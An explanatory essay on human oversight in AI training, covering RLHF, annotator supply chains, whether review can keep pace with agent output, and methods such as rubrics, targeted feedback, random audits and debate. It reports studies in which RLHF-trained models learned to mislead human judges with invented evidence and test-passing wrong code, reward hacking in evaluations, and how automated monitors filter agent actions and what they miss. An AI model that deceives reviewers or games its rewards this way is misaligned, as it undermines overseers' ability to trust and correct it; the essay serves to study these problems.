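# Human oversight of AI training and whether verified annotator identity can help it scale

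## What do people judge when an AI model is trained, and who are they?

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Much of that text is what people have put on the web. For example, OpenAI's public summary of the training content of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, lists Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, among the sources. After this stage, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a large Meta model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave the right name but then continued with irrelevant web text, including a passage on plant breeders' rights.

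Developers close the gap with a second stage, post-training, in which they pay people for their judgement. These people, called annotators, label, compare, write or grade the material that trains or tests a model. The best-known post-training technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Annotators judge which of two model answers is better, and RLHF uses these judgements, called preference comparisons. Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and RLHF relies on that difference.

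### From a choice on a screen to a changed model

In an example from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is sympathetic and suggests one practice run and then rest, while answer B tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. An annotator reads both and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic used an early scale with eight steps and no option for a tie. For training, the researchers kept only which answer the annotator preferred.

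One click changes nothing yet. The developer collects thousands of them and fits a reward model, which is a second language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two scores. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties them to the annotator's choice like this:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

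If $r_A - r_B = 1$, then $\exp(-1)$ is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, so the reward model predicts that A would win about 73% of such judgements. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction because only the gap matters, so a score is not an absolute measure of quality.

The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty. For each recorded choice, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the annotator picked. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when the annotator picks B. Unexpected choices have a larger effect on the scores than expected ones, and here choosing B pushes them about 2.7 times as strongly as choosing A. Developers want this when the dissenting annotator has spotted something, but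 it also happens when the annotator was tired or guessing.

Once the reward model is trained, no annotator needs to read anything. The model in training writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes higher-scoring answers more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later work. Annotators wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to another 33,000. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The team also penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments, and a model optimised hard against it ends up exploiting its mistakes.

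To save time, annotators on the InstructGPT project ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When the team treated them as separate data points, the reward model overfitted (it fit its training examples too closely to score new ones well) after a single pass, so the team kept each ranking together as one item. The annotators preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

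Such a choice shows only that one answer seemed better than the other, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference data like the answer key of a mathematics dataset, because annotators follow instructions and work under time pressure, reasonable annotators disagree, and some reward a confident answer that is false. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 50% agreement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

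Comparisons also become less useful as the model changes, because reward models work best when annotators have compared answers from the current model or a closely related one. A developer that trains in several rounds therefore asks its annotators for new comparisons in each round.

### The rest of the work

People do more than make comparisons when an AI model is trained. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) distinguishes labelling, where the task tends to be objective (which objects appear in this image?), from collecting feedback, where it tends to be subjective (is this content harmful?). Much of the newer work falls somewhere between the two, because the annotator has to write down what a good answer would be before anyone can grade one.

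Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 annotators for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine that also circulates in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One of them, called Katya in the feature, joined several hundred others on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric, which is a detailed list of the criteria that make an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Some annotators grade rubrics. Others use rubrics to grade a chatbot's answers, or write out every step towards the ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud.

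Developers need rubrics to judge work that computers can't check on their own. A computer can test whether code runs, and models have improved at programming by trial and error against such tests. There is no equivalent test for a financial analysis, so developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can define one. In the most elaborate version, a team of consultants or lawyers spends days role-playing the staff of a fictional company and produces a hundred or more emails, meeting notes and forecasts (one fictional company was a mining firm considering a move into data centres). A second team then uses the files to set tasks that the model will fail.

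Workers use the word "stumper" for a task designed to find something the model can't do. In adversarial testing, usually called red-teaming, the tester looks for harmful behavior instead, by trying to coax the model into helping with fraud or an attack, for example.

Annotators also check facts. The InstructGPT annotators answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether it made things up. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied, they found invented material in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. At first they also marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it forced people to speculate about how the text might later be used, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

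The same annotators carried out the final evaluation. They had put helpfulness to the user first during training, but were now instructed to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI also hired a second group, who had produced none of the training data, to check that the model had not learned only the first group's preferences. The second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first.

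### What the leading developers still report

People outside the AI companies don't know how much the newest models rely on human judgements and how much on AI feedback (judgements by a model in place of an annotator). Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the business. He thinks models have replaced people unevenly. Models now write most of the example answers, except on the hardest problems. Academic studies find that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback for preference comparisons, but the leading developers still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, while people still create the tests and establish the correct answers. The replacement has gone furthest in mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can supply the reward directly, without human preferences.

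The developers' own documents are consistent with that account, though they give limited detail. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports results on difficult requests taken partly from real use and partly from "adversarial human red-teaming", so people still devise some of the attacks. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 5 reports how often the model responded harmlessly and how often it refused needlessly on suites of tests. Figures like these could come from human graders or from a model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi complained about the growing automation of Anthropic's evaluations for an earlier model, and wrote that Claude did most of the evaluating in that model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a release). Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for Claude Opus 4.7, and describes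 post-training towards the values in a written constitution.

### Who the annotators are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them with a test that measured, among other things, their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. OpenAI's researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

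An industry of intermediaries has since grown up between AI developers and the people who do the judging. bianet names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among these platforms. A developer signs a contract with one of these companies, and the two agree on long written instructions. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over six weeks in Lambert's example. The developer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, and has to book mathematicians or programmers weeks ahead. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews, found workers employed through further layers of contractors below these companies.

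The supply chain hides developers and annotators from each other. On Mercor's projects, managers refer only to "the client", every project has a code name, and a worker who guesses the client's identity is forbidden to tell even a colleague, according to 凤凰网. A developer that buys judgements by the batch presumably knows its annotators mainly through what the data company tells it. The data company may never have met them either, since applicants to these platforms typically have a video interview with an AI avatar. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of its applicants.

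The companies' figures for the size of this workforce need careful reading. Outlier, which Scale AI runs, advertises more than 900,000 "verified" experts in 52 countries and more than $600 million paid out. That averages about $670 per expert, or some 45 hours of work in total at $15 an hour, the median wage in the American survey. Most of the 900,000 have presumably done little or no work. Scale itself claims more than 700,000 graduates, a total that probably overlaps with Outlier's. Mercor gives a more useful figure of about 30,000 professionals working on its platform in a given week. For the United States in 2024, Scale counted nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" in annotation and about 9,000 direct full-time jobs.

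Even active annotators often wait for work. Two-thirds of the workers in the American survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. A communications specialist told bianet that her project tripled its workforce while her own hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks. A long register gives the company people to call on at short notice, but its length is a poor measure of how much judging gets done.

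The people who judge have changed too. Eckman and colleagues describe general crowd workers, whom platforms recruit in large numbers for short tasks, as quick and cheap but variable in quality. Domain experts are good but expensive and scarce. Outlier says it was founded during the surge in demand for expert data in 2023, and Fast Company Middle East reports that Scale sometimes recruits scholars with doctorates. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes at least 300 people who answered questions that a doctoral student might face, spending about two hours on each, for OpenAI's use. One question asked how best to test thousands of genetic variants on a budget of less than $50,000.

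Once a model writes better than the average annotator, it learns little from that annotator's example answers, so the developer looks for people with expertise the model still lacks. Recruiters define expertise broadly and have advertised for chefs, private detectives, police sergeants and a specialist in the humour of North American teenagers.

### Judging in training and judging in use

"Human oversight" can also mean approving a model's individual actions once it is in use. An annotator who compares two draft emails during training shapes how the model will tend to behave. Later, when the finished model is working as somebody's assistant, a person may have to click "approve" before it sends a real email. That person decides whether one particular action goes ahead.

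If an approver mistakenly approves a bad email, only that email is affected. One annotator's mistake has little effect, but a mistake that many annotators share passes into the reward model and then into the answers everyone gets. The approver is usually the model's user or a colleague, whose identity can be established by an ordinary login, while an annotator may live on another continent and be known to the developer only through two or three other companies.

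People who test a model before release, like those who judge its outputs during training, assess samples of its behaviour and cannot veto its later actions. A chatbot's thumbs-up button makes the distinction between training and use slightly less clear, because it collects judgements from unpaid, unscreened users, and those judgements may be used in the next round of training.

Models now produce far more work than people can read. Whether human judgement in training and testing can keep pace, and whether verifying annotators' identities helps it do so, depends on three questions that have to be answered separately: whether enough people are judging, whether they are who they claim to be, and whether their judgements are right.

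## Can human review keep pace with the growth of models?

Whether human review can keep up with a model depends on how many outputs the model produces, how long a person takes to judge one, and how often that judgement is right. A team with too few reviewers can still look at every output by hurrying, but it will miss more mistakes. A promise that people will review all of a model's work therefore means little without some idea of how long they will spend on each output and how often they will be wrong.

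### The number of outputs

The 33,000 rankings used to train InstructGPT in 2022 amount to roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs of answers. Meta reported more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023.

According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month.

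The old and new figures measure different things, because a comparison is a judgement that somebody made, while an agent's output is something that somebody might have to judge. The new figures still allow a rough estimate of how many people complete human review would require. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent finishes a piece of work every four hours and that a person needs 15 minutes to judge it. The 30,000 agents then finish 180,000 pieces a day. Judging them takes 45,000 hours, which is full-time work for 5,625 people reviewing eight hours a day. If the reviewers work five days a week and the agents run all seven, the number rises to 7,875.

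Agents can work around the clock, which is three human shifts, so the calculation (before weekends) reduces to this:

$$\text{reviewers} = 3 \times \text{agents} \times \frac{\text{time to judge a piece}}{\text{time to produce it}}$$

Fifteen minutes is one sixteenth of four hours, and three times 30,000 divided by 16 is 5,625 reviewers. The result depends heavily on that fraction, and four hours may be too long. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in which the median stretch of work without human intervention lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand did not pass 45 minutes until January 2026. If the agents on the internal platform finished something every 45 minutes and a review still took 15, Anthropic would need 30,000 reviewers, one for every agent. But shorter work is probably quicker to review, and many agents may be working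 on parts of a larger job whose intermediate steps nobody needs to read.

The billion decisions give a second estimate that doesn't depend on the length of a piece of work. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for some 16,500 people. Ten seconds is also a guess, and it is a short time to understand what an agent is doing.

Even the highest of these estimates is about the size of Mercor's weekly workforce, so the numbers of people are plausible. But these reviewers would have to understand AI research, and they would cover only one platform at one company. The formula also includes no economies of scale, so doubling the number of agents doubles the number of reviewers if nothing else changes.

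### The time it takes to judge one

The tasks that AI models can complete are getting longer. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures this by paying skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, recording how long they take, and testing AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January and re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models. However, the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

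METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, using the time a person would need. It doesn't measure how long an agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the Mythos result as a finding that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, an interpretation METR explicitly rejects. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Nearly all of these tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. The people who set the human times had no prior context, so someone already familiar with a project would probably be quicker.

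METR doesn't measure how long a person needs to check the result, but its figures make 15 minutes look short. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a reviewer would have those 15 minutes to judge four hours of its output, which would take a person 16 hours to produce. Two hours seems more reasonable for a careful reading, and it raises the number of reviewers in the example from 5,625 to 45,000.

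Some long tasks are quick to check. If the task was to speed up a program, a reviewer can time it and run the tests. But METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of by algorithm, which suggests that automatic tests pass much work that would fail a closer review.

Reviewers can't rely on a model's average record to decide what to skip. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Reviewers can infer very little from a task's length about which group it falls into.

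Studies that measure grading time directly use much smaller pieces of work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave computer science and engineering students ten minutes to decide whether a program for a short algorithmic problem was correct. The students took about nine minutes and were still often wrong.

Human checking slows down even METR's mostly automatic evaluations. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes around a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Much of the delay comes from broken infrastructure and faulty tasks, but several people also have to check every run flagged as a possible reward hack, in which the model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. METR says it has limited capacity, and its list of recent models without a published horizon includes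 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis before publication, and one of its co-founders accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. If METR is right, annotators have less time with each model. This matters most for preference comparisons, because developers have to renew them as the model changes.

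### A company that doubled its output of code

Programmers have already run into this problem. At most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before it goes into the shared code. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It cites Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one stage of a process helps only until the other stages take most of the time. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, even instant writing would make the whole process only five times faster.

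*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

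The company coped mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

The total amount of human review increased even though these percentages fell. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the percentages imply that people looked at about 2.4 times as many as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so commenting per person hardly changed. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

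This looks like a limit on attention. The reviewers were the company's own staff, so it already knew who they were, and a better identity check would not have produced more comments.

It is harder to tell whether the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate (the share of pull requests that make it into the shared code) fell from 91% to 85%. The researchers call this "essentially flat", and the decline is small, but it means the share left out rose from 9% to 15%. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but stress that these measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

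The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. It's also possible that the human reviewers never caught much, or that the damage takes longer than a few months to appear. The study can't separate these explanations because the company didn't randomly assign changes to human or automated review. The company was also an unusually favourable case, since it adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limit on spending on the tools. The study describes the company's productivity gains as an upper bound.

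Evidence from other projects mostly points the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that rate held steady. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

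Review rates were lowest for contributors the study calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once. Colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, or 40% when the analysis followed a fixed set of active repositories. The rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of these people were already working with little review.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with no ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For changes written without AI, the pattern was reversed, as a cautious project would want.

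*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) is the main counterexample. Pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those written by people, which the paper interprets as a sign of greater reviewer engagement. These pull requests also merged faster. However, comment counts are weak evidence of human attention unless they exclude comments written by software. At the company He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of the comments.

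### How often unaided people are right

Counting reviews doesn't show whether the reviewers were right. Measuring that requires tasks with known answers. Wen and colleagues used two kinds. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. They then trained small models with RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

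For the reading questions, the team hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The team sampled 250 questions for each task.

RLHF made people more likely to approve the outputs, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but it barely made the outputs more correct. The reviewers got worse at their job:

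| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Incorrect outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions; a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading questions; a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

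The reading questions had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time. In the first row, people ended up wrong more often than that. Lack of effort does not explain the errors, since they used their full three minutes on both the earlier and later outputs, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of the reviewers made more mistakes on the later outputs, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

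The models had learned to make errors that people don't catch. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer would sometimes contradict itself or cite irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests reviewers tended to write. In one case, the program from after RLHF passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one. But the later program passed every test its reviewer tried, while the earlier one often failed the first.

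Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. The rewards only approximated correctness, so training reinforced answers that scored well without being correct. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This helps somewhat in mathematics and programming, but much less with legal memos or advice, where developers have no automatic check to use as the reward and would find it hard to notice the problem.

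Agreement between reviewers wouldn't necessarily reveal their mistakes. On the programming task, different student reviewers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the program was correct, but 0.59 with whether it passed two easy tests. The students agreed with one another partly because they took the same shortcuts. A developer that used agreement to measure quality would have overrated this group.

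Suppose a tenth of the 180,000 daily pieces of work are wrong. Reviewers who approve 29.6% of incorrect work would let about 5,300 of them through each day, and reviewers who approve 47.9% would let through about 8,600. If a company hires more reviewers to do the same job in the same time, they will read more of the work but miss the same share of the mistakes in what they read.

More time would probably help. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. People had three minutes, so they had to skim. The "correct" answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people can evidently answer such questions well under better conditions. But three to five people reading for 15 minutes each is 15 to 25 times as much work as one person spending three minutes. Even careful annotators don't fully protect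 a developer if the reward model reproduces their judgments imperfectly. The reward model in the first row of the table was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, and the model trained against it still became more misleading.

It isn't clear how far these error rates apply to current systems. The experiment used models with about seven billion parameters, only two kinds of task, and simple verdicts of right or wrong. It didn't compare experts with novices, so it doesn't show how much of the error a developer could avoid by hiring better-qualified reviewers. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on problems like these, which leaves less for a reviewer to catch, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The 2024 experiment can't show which effect is larger.

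### Do people need to see every output?

Human reviewers don't have to look at everything, although the calculations above assume they do. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that an automated system screens every action by Anthropic's agents before they carry it out, and blocks about one in 47,000. According to Mint, a second automated system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person.

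At 15 minutes each, the 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 625 people a 40-hour week to review. The 50 would take one person about a day and a half. RLHF similarly relies on reducing human work, since the reward model does the scoring in place of people.

This deals well with the volume of output. Human review doesn't have to grow in proportion to it, and no developer needs to adopt the policy that would require the thousands of reviewers in the example. It does much less to ensure that the verdicts are correct. If people see 50 cases a week, each wrong verdict matters more, and those cases are presumably among the hardest to judge. Because automated monitors select the cases, people are also unlikely to see kinds of misbehaviour that the monitors don't detect. Random sampling would avoid that problem, but a small random sample will usually miss anything rare. The value of a limited number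 of judgements therefore depends on how the developer selects the cases and what it does with the verdicts.

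## How can a limited number of human judgements guide much more training?

Developers can make each human judgement guide more training by teaching a model to imitate it, or by writing down the principle behind it for a model to apply. They can also save people's time for the cases that need it most, and help them with those cases. These methods greatly reduce the number of judgements people have to make, but none guarantees that the judgements are right, and several can spread one person's mistake to many other cases.

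### Reward models

A reward model learns from people's comparisons and can then score answers nobody has read. It can be more accurate than the labels it learns from, because careless mistakes by different annotators partly cancel out. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) relied on this effect with two public sets of preference comparisons. In HH-RLHF, annotators compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in TL;DR they compared summaries of Reddit posts. After training on these labels, the reward model still disagreed with 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

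The researchers reversed these labels and trained a model on the result. Compared with training on the original labels, this raised the model's win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. A Claude model picked the winners, so the improvement is weak evidence that the annotators had been wrong.

Mistakes that annotators share don't cancel out, and collecting more labels from the same people only makes the reward model learn those mistakes more reliably.

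### Written principles and rubrics

With AI feedback, people write the principles and a model makes the comparisons. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of the task, a short list of criteria (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for HH-RLHF) and two answers. GPT-4o wrote a brief rationale and named the better answer. A developer can train a reward model on these choices as if annotators had made them. Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* that in Constitutional AI, a well-known version of the method, human influence comes through a curated set of examples, rules or principles.

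The quality of GPT-4o's labels depends on the task. Measured against the partly reversed human labels, their accuracy was 74.7% on HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) and 78.8% on TL;DR (summaries). On TL;DR, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels beat the starting model 59.2% of the time, almost as often as one trained on human labels (60.2%). On HH-RLHF, it won only 49.2% of the time, so training produced no measurable improvement.

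Xu and colleagues also tried to improve a set of AI labels without human help, by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the labels that it fitted best. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. A model can misapply a principle consistently, and retraining it on its own judgements adds no information that would correct the mistake.

Rubrics written by experts leave less room for interpretation than a short list of principles. Wang and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe how a model can do the grading. It receives the instructions, the answer and the definition of each grade, and it grades one criterion at a time. The final score is a weighted average:

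$$S = \sum_i w_i \frac{g_i}{G_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade on criterion $i$, $G_i$ is the highest possible grade, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. In Meta's example, helpfulness and truthfulness each count for 30% and harmlessness for 40%. Grades of 3, 2 and 5 out of 5 give 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.40, or 70%. If the score falls below a threshold the researchers chose, the answer goes back for revision. Meta used this system to check what annotators had written, but the arithmetic is the same when a model grades another model's answer.

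A weighted average can hide a serious failure. With Meta's example weights, an answer with full marks for helpfulness and harmlessness but only 1 out of 5 for truthfulness scores 76%, which is higher than the 70% above. A developer who anticipates this can prevent it by setting a minimum grade for truthfulness. A fault that no criterion covers is a larger risk, because training against the rubric does not penalize it and may even teach the model to produce it if it raises scores on the rubric's criteria.

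Detailed instructions don't always help the grader, either. When Wang and colleagues prepared a smaller model to classify social media comments, they found that adding a category's definition to the prompt could make the model perform worse.

### Sending the difficult cases to people

If a model labels three quarters of the comparisons correctly, people would ideally look only at the remaining quarter. Nobody knows in advance which quarter that is. RLTHF, which stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, tries to find it as follows:

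1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels.
2. For each pair, they subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the answer it chose. A large positive gap means the label fits a pattern that the reward model has learned. A small or negative gap suggests that the label may be wrong.
3. They reverse the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone, and send the next most doubtful pairs to people.
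4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more influence, together with the AI labels that look most reliable. Then they repeat the process.

Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. With human labels for about 9,700 of the 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF (6%), accuracy on new comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With labels for about 6,500 of the 93,000 pairs in TL;DR (7%), it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much on HH-RLHF, and five times as much on TL;DR, as a label on a randomly chosen pair did.

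The percentages leave out a lot of human work, though. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, after the researchers had reversed a quarter or a fifth of them as described above. They chose which labels to reverse using a reward model trained on all the original ones, so the experiment depended on 100% of the human labels. Labels cleaned by one reward model are presumably also easier for another to learn.

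A developer starting from scratch would have only the uncleaned kind. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs that their method sends to them. They expect annotators to make fewer mistakes when they have less to label, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Difficult pairs probably also take longer to judge, so 6% of the labels could easily take more than 6% of the work.

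Consistent errors by GPT-4o are also hard to find with this method. If GPT-4o always favours the same kind of bad answer, the reward model learns to favour it too. The gap between the scores is then large and positive, so the label looks reliable. To guard against this, RLTHF has people check a sample of the reliable-looking labels before it continues. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs from HH-RLHF.

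### Random audits

How much can a small random sample reveal? Suppose that a proportion $p$ of a model's outputs contain a certain fault, and that a reviewer examines $n$ outputs chosen at random. Each output has a probability of $1-p$ of being free of the fault, so the probability of seeing no fault at all is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, the developer needs that probability to be no more than 5%:

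$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a fault in 1% of outputs, $n$ is 299; for 0.1% it is 2,995, and for 0.01% about 30,000. When $p$ is small, $n$ is approximately $3/p$. An audit of 160 pairs, like the check in RLTHF, can reliably detect only errors that affect at least about 1.9% of the labels.

The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs, so a developer needs 299 samples whether its agents produce 180,000 pieces of work a day, as in the earlier example, or a hundred times as many. At 15 minutes each, 299 reviews take about 75 hours, compared with 45,000 hours to review all of one day's work. Few other forms of human oversight require less work per output as models produce more.

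Rare faults still take a lot of work to find. A fault rate of 0.01% means 18 faulty pieces of work a day in that example, and an audit that could reliably find one of them would take 7,500 hours. An audit of 299 pieces could find no faults even if there were well over a thousand a day. At Anthropic, automated monitors select the 50 cases a week that reach a person. If the company drew those 50 at random instead, they would reliably reveal only faults present in about 6% or more of the work. Random audits can therefore supplement the monitors, but not replace them.

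The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault. If reviewers catch only a fraction $s$ of the faults in the samples they check, $p$ becomes $ps$. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students approved 47.9% of the incorrect programs the model wrote after RLHF, so they caught 52.1%. At that rate, an audit for a 1% fault needs 574 samples instead of 299. Reviewers will also reject some correct samples, so somebody has to confirm each suspected fault. If no reviewer can recognise the fault, $s$ is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

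### Critique and debate

Several methods are meant to raise $s$, the reviewer's chance of noticing a fault. In one, called critique, a model lists the problems in another model's answer, and a person decides whether those problems are real. One such model, CriticGPT, finds bugs in programs. Wang and colleagues note that people wrote more comprehensive critiques when they could see its comments.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a person, or a weaker model, decides who is right. The developer can then use the verdict as a training signal. The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem alone, because each debater has a reason to expose errors in the other's case. Debate works only if it is easier to argue convincingly for the truth than for a falsehood, and researchers have been testing whether it is.

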